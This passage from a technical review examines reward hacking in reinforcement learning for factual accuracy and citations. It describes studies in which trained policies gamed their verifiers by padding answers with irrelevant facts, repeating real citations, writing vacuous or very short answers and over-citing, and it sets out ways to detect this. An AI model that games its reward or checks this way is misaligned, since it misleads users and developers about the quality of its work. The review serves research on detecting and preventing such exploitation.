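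The sequence of shortcuts is better supported than the ranking because the changes in behavior are too large to be noise. For example, 98% of samples made no search. However, the sequence was observed in only one policy, trained with one verifier.

### Rewarding detail and relevance

Another approach adds rewards for the qualities that the factuality score leaves out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). Their verifier, VeriScore, measures factual precision by using a language model to extract the claims from an answer and check each one against web search results.

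For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, the reward was

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W.

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. During training, the judge was the untrained Llama model. For the evaluation, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. A win rate below 50% means GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often.

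| Training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Precision alone | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
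| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers more accurate but less useful according to GPT-4o. The researchers had warned that such a reward leads to short answers, yet the number of supported claims rose. This may be because their precision term already rewards some detail: a perfect answer earns 0.50 with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with fifty. Instead of shortening its answers, the policy added true statements that were less relevant to the question.

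Adding the detail term increased precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell further. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The size of the drop in win rate is still surprising, because at λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. Differences between runs may explain part of the drop.

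The relevance term restored the win rate and lowered precision by 1.6 points. But both the reward and the evaluation relied on language-model judges, whose ratings can depend on tone as well as relevance, and no people rated the answers. The evaluation did use the original VeriScore models rather than the faster version used in training, which makes it somewhat more independent of the reward.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discourages long answers, whereas the medical runs penalized short ones. It also uses a preference model to reward general quality.

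In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a language-model judge scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. It also penalizes irrelevant citations so that the agent doesn't cite everything it retrieved.

A term added to the reward can also be exploited. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a model that received an extra reward for the share of its statute citations that were authentic. The model raised this share by citing real statutes repeatedly. For example, an answer with three real citations and one invented one scores 75%, but citing each real statute three times raises the score to 90% without removing the invented citation.

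### Penalizing only contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with documents retrieved from the web. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. They compared this reward with VeriScore in training Qwen3-8B.

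| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| General quality, scored by a judge | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary, contradictions only | 37.5% | 53.9% |

AlpacaEval uses a language-model judge to compare answers to general instructions. Rewarding VeriScore alone again reduced errors but made the answers less useful, because the policy wrote irrelevant facts and broad, trivially true statements. With the binary reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). When the model could decline short factual questions, it declined 55.2% of one set, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

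The comparison may favour the binary reward, because the researchers may not have applied the same stopping rule to both runs. They say they stopped training when any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore policy's AlpacaEval result fell by 23%.

The policy can also earn the binary reward more often by making fewer claims, because each claim is a chance to contradict a document. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being flagged as a contradiction, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time. With a KL penalty of 0.001, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers. Raising the penalty to 0.003 restored the content while keeping most of the gain in accuracy.

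This result contradicts the claim that regularization can't help, since the weaker penalty is the one Ji and colleagues used in all their runs. A penalty of 0.003 may not work elsewhere, because Pham and colleagues saw shortcuts even at 0.04. The formula for the best policy doesn't explain why 0.001 and 0.003 gave different results, since at both penalties it multiplies the odds of an accepted answer over a rejected one by at least e³³³. The difference must come from how training proceeds over a limited number of steps.

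Scoring contradictions claim by claim did not work as well. When the reward was the share of claims that no document contradicted, the policy wrote true but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The researchers conclude that their reward works because it is binary and covers the whole answer.

For attribution, a contradiction-only reward has a more basic limitation, because it accepts every neutral statement. If a source doesn't give the height of the Harwick lighthouse, "The Harwick lighthouse is 30 metres tall" earns full reward with a citation to that source. The same happens when the search finds only irrelevant documents. Accepting neutral statements can be reasonable if the goal is to reduce false statements, since a true statement may be missing from the retrieved documents, but such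 a reward can't teach a policy to cite sources that support what it writes.

### Search agents rewarded only for correct answers

A developer might avoid an exploitable verifier by leaving citations out of the reward and hoping that they improve along with the answers. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this approach with three search agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All three earned rewards for final answers that matched a reference, but not for citations. One of them, R-Search, also earned rewards for steps in its searches.

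The study measures whether a citation points to the passage that the model actually used, which is a stricter requirement than attribution. A model can write an answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to support it. Khan and Bhuyan looked for such behaviour in three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. A program copies four consecutive words from a cited sentence and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
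3. The model answers again, and the program checks whether the sentence now cites the altered passage.

In one example, the base model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about him. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the original article was still available. Without the added words, the input and output would have been the same as before, so the words caused the change in citation.

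The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was significantly better than the base model on any dataset. R-Search was worse on all four, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8 points).

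The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. It rules out a large improvement on NQ or HAGRID, where 7 points would halve the rate, but could have missed a smaller one. On RAGTruth, a 7-point improvement was impossible because the base rate was only 2.9%.

The agents had learned to search over several turns, but in this test they received fixed passages and couldn't search. They may cite differently when they choose their own passages. The test also covers only questions that a model answered in the required format, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model.

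A model told to use only the passages might also move its citation for a good reason, since the altered passage contains some of the answer's words. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explains the move. The words added in the Ledger example don't specify his role, so the cartoon summary is at best weak support.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using the test as a penalty during training, which would need no judge, but they haven't tried it. The program always adds the copied words at the end of a passage, so a policy could avoid the penalty by ignoring the ends of passages when it chooses citations.

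## Detecting exploitation with other verifiers and human readers

To detect exploitation, developers can train the policy with one verifier and score saved versions of it, called checkpoints, with a held-out verifier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design to produce their overoptimization curves, with the gold model as the second scorer. Suppose the training verifier gives support rates of 70%, 85% and 97% at three checkpoints, and the held-out verifier gives 62%, 76% and 71%. The 8-point gap at the first checkpoint only means that the held-out verifier is stricter. After the second checkpoint, the training verifier's rate keeps rising while the held-out verifier's rate falls, so exploitation probably began around then.

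Whether the gap widens therefore matters more than its size. In Roit and colleagues' summarization runs, for example, the gap between the checker and the human raters was wide but barely changed during training.

A widening gap between the two verifiers' scores doesn't show which verifier is wrong. If the held-out verifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a source, its score will fall when the policy starts to use later passages, even if it uses them accurately. So people have to read some of the statements on which the verifiers disagree.

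The absence of a gap between two verifiers' scores is even weaker evidence, because both verifiers can make the same false acceptances. They can also both correctly accept a useless sentence, such as "A song was released.", which one of Pham and colleagues' policies learned to write.

Some outside check is necessary because the training run can't reveal false acceptances. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The same verdicts could occur whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, and training would proceed identically in both cases. No program can therefore distinguish the two cases from the prompts, answers, verdicts and model weights alone. A person can distinguish them by comparing the answers with their sources, because that comparison adds information about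 correctness.

### A training verifier against a panel of judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) used a panel of three judges as the held-out verifier. The reward was based on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, and a language-model judge decided which criteria each answer met. Rubrics can cover more than attribution, such as completeness, safety warnings or formatting, and the judge doesn't compare the answer with a source. The paper's error rates therefore don't apply to attribution verifiers, but its method of checking answers with a held-out panel does.

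The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a panel of judges. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the last checkpoint and calculated the weighted share that all three judges rejected. They call this the exploitation rate. The table also shows the share of all criteria that, before training, each verifier credited but a majority of the panel rejected.

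| Training verifier | Questions | Credited against the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise even if false credits haven't become more common. If a policy gains 30 genuine new credits and 20 false ones, the rate is 40%. If it later gains 10 genuine credits and 20 false ones, the rate is 67%. Other results strengthen the case for exploitation. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B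 ended at 0.316. The exploitation rate rose similarly for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, when they were trained with the weak verifier.

The evidence that the strong verifier was exploited is weaker. Measured against labels from medical and science experts, the panel judges had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, and the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 and 80.1. The panel was therefore not clearly more accurate when the two disagreed. Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates conservative because all three judges must reject a criterion, but some of those unanimous rejections may be wrong. The panel could also miss some exploitation because one of its judges, GPT-5.4, comes from OpenAI, as do both training verifiers, and may share their errors.

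In 32.9% of the 53,447 cases where a verifier wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In 21.1%, the answer merely addressed the right topic. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in similar proportions. A more accurate second verifier may therefore still have the same kinds of blind spot.

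To test the rubric itself, the panel judges separately compared answers from before and after training with the strong verifier, once with the rubric and once without it. On the medical questions, they preferred the trained model for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model for 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubric was an incomplete reward because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and little of it penalized errors or padding.

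For attribution, the equivalent would be to ask judges which answer is more useful, without telling them to count supported statements. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models as the judges for this comparison, so human judges would still need to make it. They also trained each configuration only once.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need the panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those answers are without it. In each run, this measure correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). The method doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof, because it assumes that the policy answers well when the rubric is in its prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues used the panel to confirm that assumption. The method doesn't transfer directly to a plain attribution reward, which has no list of required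 content to put in the prompt.

### Putting several verifiers into the reward

Before researchers used panels to evaluate policies, they tried using several reward models to train policies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores. The first takes the average, which a policy can exploit if just one model overrates an answer. The second takes the lowest score, which prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. The third lowers the average when the models disagree.

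All three fail when every member makes the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how different the members need to be in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five T5 models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a summarization task, the summary that a single reward model picked from several samples beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for a pretraining ensemble.

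In one task, Eisenstein and colleagues used an entailment reward for one-sentence news summaries, as Roit and colleagues had done. The ensembles helped little. With each individual reward model and with the ensemble, the summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues present this as an error the models share, but an entailment model may be right to accept a short summary without figures. If so, the reward was incomplete, and adding more entailment models could not have helped.

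The study also shows that a held-out scorer can mislead. On the tasks with human preference data, the main evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same data as the rewards. PaLM 2, a general model prompted as a judge, detected declines in quality that this evaluator missed.

More recent models still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Suppose two attribution verifiers each accept 10% of unsupported statements. If their errors were independent, 1% of unsupported statements would get past both. With a correlation of 0.56, about 6% would (0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9).

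Choosing frontier models from different companies as judges made little difference, because their errors were about as correlated as those of Google's own models. The average correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07, which would reduce the joint rate in the example to 1.6%. A weaker but different verifier can therefore be worth adding as a check, although it will raise more false alarms.

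Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same problem on entailment. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. If φ is the average correlation of the judges' errors, k judges are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2. All nine agreed on 319 pairs, and the majority of people disagreed with them on 29 of those.

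That 9% error rate overstates the risk of shared false acceptances. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of the errors were predictions of contradiction, which an attribution verifier would count as "unsupported" and so would not accept.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) puts an ensemble of language-model judges into the reward and uses their disagreement as part of the training signal. Those judges can't serve as held-out verifiers, so evaluating the policy requires different verifiers.

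### Retraining on the policy's own answers

A developer could also retrain the verifier during the run. People would label statements that the policy wrote and the verifier accepted. The developer would then train the verifier on these labels and continue training the policy with the new version.

Moya and colleagues tested a related method that leaves the verifier unchanged. They obtained correct labels for a sample of accepted answers and used them to adjust the policy's updates, making the labelled errors less likely. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell as the verifier's reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the fall in correctness. This suggests that labels for the policy's own answers are useful, but it doesn't show that retraining the verifier would work equally well.

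Retraining could also introduce new weaknesses. When Aarnes and Setty trained a model to detect altered figures, it became worse at comparing numbers in another dataset. A retrained verifier therefore needs testing on labeled examples it wasn't trained on, including some from the policy's newest answers.

### Runs in which the true score is known

A detection method is hard to evaluate when nobody knows how much exploitation there is to find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by planting biases in a judge, so the researchers know which exploit a detector should find.

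In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true reward can be computed exactly. A small program allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. The model being trained explains the decision by citing the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers can compute exactly which features matter. The true reward combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that matter. Recall is the share of features in a sufficient reason (a set of features whose values guarantee the decision) that the model cited.

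Before training, the policy's true score was 0.731. Training on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs. When the reward came from a verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, that verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, because the policy learned to cite extra features. In one late answer, it cited eight features where three were enough. Citing every passage after a sentence raises ALCE's citation recall in the same way. A held-out verifier that ignored superfluous citations would not have detected the problem either.

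Before training, the researchers had predicted this failure by testing the verifiers on constructed explanations, some accurate and others incomplete, padded or irrelevant. For pairs with different true scores, they calculated how often a verifier preferred the worse explanation, counting each tie as half an error. This selection error was 20.8% for the verifier that ignored padding and 50.4% for one that checked only the final decision. The test helped predict which kind of failure would occur, but the amount of damage varied between experimental setups. A language-model judge used as the reward did no harm on this task.

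### Testing a reward with deliberately poor systems

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) applied a similar test to an evaluation metric. The benchmark changes one fact in a scientific manuscript and measures how many of the dependent sentences a language model then updates. Before interpreting the models' results, Kruthof set passing limits and then scored deliberately bad programs. They returned the manuscript unchanged, made only half the required edits, returned nothing, added hedges without correcting anything, or cut off the end. None of these programs earned undeserved credit, but the result for the truncated manuscripts was indeterminate on the main dataset and shouldn't count as a pass.

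Before using a reward, developers can test it in the same way that EditPropBench's metric was tested, although that metric was not a training reward. Suppose a user asks when the Harwick lighthouse got an electric lamp and what kind of lamp it replaced. The source has ten sentences, one of which says that an electric lamp replaced the oil lamp in 1932. An ordinary answer has three sentences: "The lighthouse got an electric lamp in 1932. It replaced an oil lamp. The change cut the board's costs." The source doesn't mention costs.

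The support rates in the table assume that every verdict is right. The last column is the support rate multiplied by the share of the two expected facts, the year and the old lamp, that appear in the answer.

| System | Answer | Support rate | Support rate × expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The three sentences above | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Copying | All ten source sentences | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | The ordinary answer and seven irrelevant source sentences | 0.9 | 0.9 |
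| Truncated | "The lighthouse got an electric lamp in 1932." | 1 | 0.5 |
| Vacuous | "The lighthouse had a lamp." | 1 | 0 |
| False refusal | "The source does not say when the lamp changed." | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged error | "The lighthouse may have got an electric lamp in 1950." | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong citation | The first two ordinary sentences, citing a page about another lighthouse | 0 | 0 |
| Empty | No text | Depends on the code | Depends on the code |

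Suppose readers prefer the ordinary answer to all the others. The support rate still ranks four of the seven non-empty poor answers above it, although the verifier has made no mistake. Counting the expected facts corrects the order for the truncated and vacuous answers, but the copied and padded answers remain above the ordinary one. Copying and padding would need a separate penalty, and the developer would have to retest the reward.

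The developer should next run the real verifier on several hundred such questions. For the false refusal, the hedged error and the wrong citation, any support rate above 0 comes from false acceptances. Even if the verifier passes, the test covers only the tricks the developer thought of. Few people would have included an answer in Chinese, for example, which Ji and colleagues' medical policy learned to write.

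### How many statements people must read

Human readers can catch errors that all the verifiers share, but small samples provide little evidence. If people read only accepted statements, they can estimate the share of those statements that the source doesn't support. To estimate the verifier's false acceptance rate, which is the share of all unsupported statements that it accepts, they must also read rejected ones.

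Suppose 5% of accepted statements being unsupported is tolerable and 10% is not. The developer sets a number of unsupported statements that triggers an alarm, chosen so that a true rate of 5% triggers it less than 5% of the time. The binomial distribution gives these results:

| Statements read | Unsupported statements that trigger the alarm | False alarms if the true rate is 5% | Detection if the true rate is 10% |
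|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 or more | 3.8% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 or more | 2.8% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 or more | 4.4% | 86% |

About 200 statements are therefore enough to tell the two rates apart fairly reliably. Comparing two checkpoints requires more statements, because both rates are uncertain. People would have to read about 340 statements from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. These figures assume that the statements are independent, so it is best to take only one from each answer.

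Mistakes by the readers can matter more than the sample size. If 5% of statements are unsupported, and readers catch all of them but also wrongly reject 5% of the supported ones, the measured rate of unsupported statements will be almost 10%. Mixing in statements whose labels are already known helps to measure these mistakes.

A held-out verifier can help human readers choose which statements to check, but they should also check some that both verifiers accepted. Suppose the held-out verifier rejects 10% of the statements that the training verifier accepted, and readers find that 60% of the rejected statements and 3% of the rest are unsupported. The overall error rate among statements the training verifier accepted is then 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 3%, or 8.7%, and both verifiers missed almost a third of these errors.

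Checking single statements also can't show that a reward is incomplete. To detect this, people have to compare whole answers from before and after training without knowing which is which.

### Observations of deployed answer engines

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on a commercial answer engine, because they have no access to its checkpoints and usually don't know how it was trained, but they can have people assess its answers. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports such an assessment of four popular engines. The answers were fluent and seemed useful, but often contained unsupported statements and inaccurate citations. Answers with higher citation precision tended to be rated less useful, and the researchers suspect this is because some engines copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited.

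This resembles what happened in Pham and colleagues' training runs, but copying can have other causes. For example, an engine's instructions might encourage quotation, or the underlying model might tend to repeat its input. Four engines are also too few to separate the effect of copying from the effects of other differences between them.

The study therefore can't show whether any of these engines had learned to exploit a verifier, or whether its developer had used one in training. Tracking one engine over time would be somewhat more informative. If copying and citation precision both rose after an update while usefulness fell, exploitation would become more plausible. But an update can change the search system, the instructions and the model at once, so outsiders would still need the developer's training records to identify the cause.
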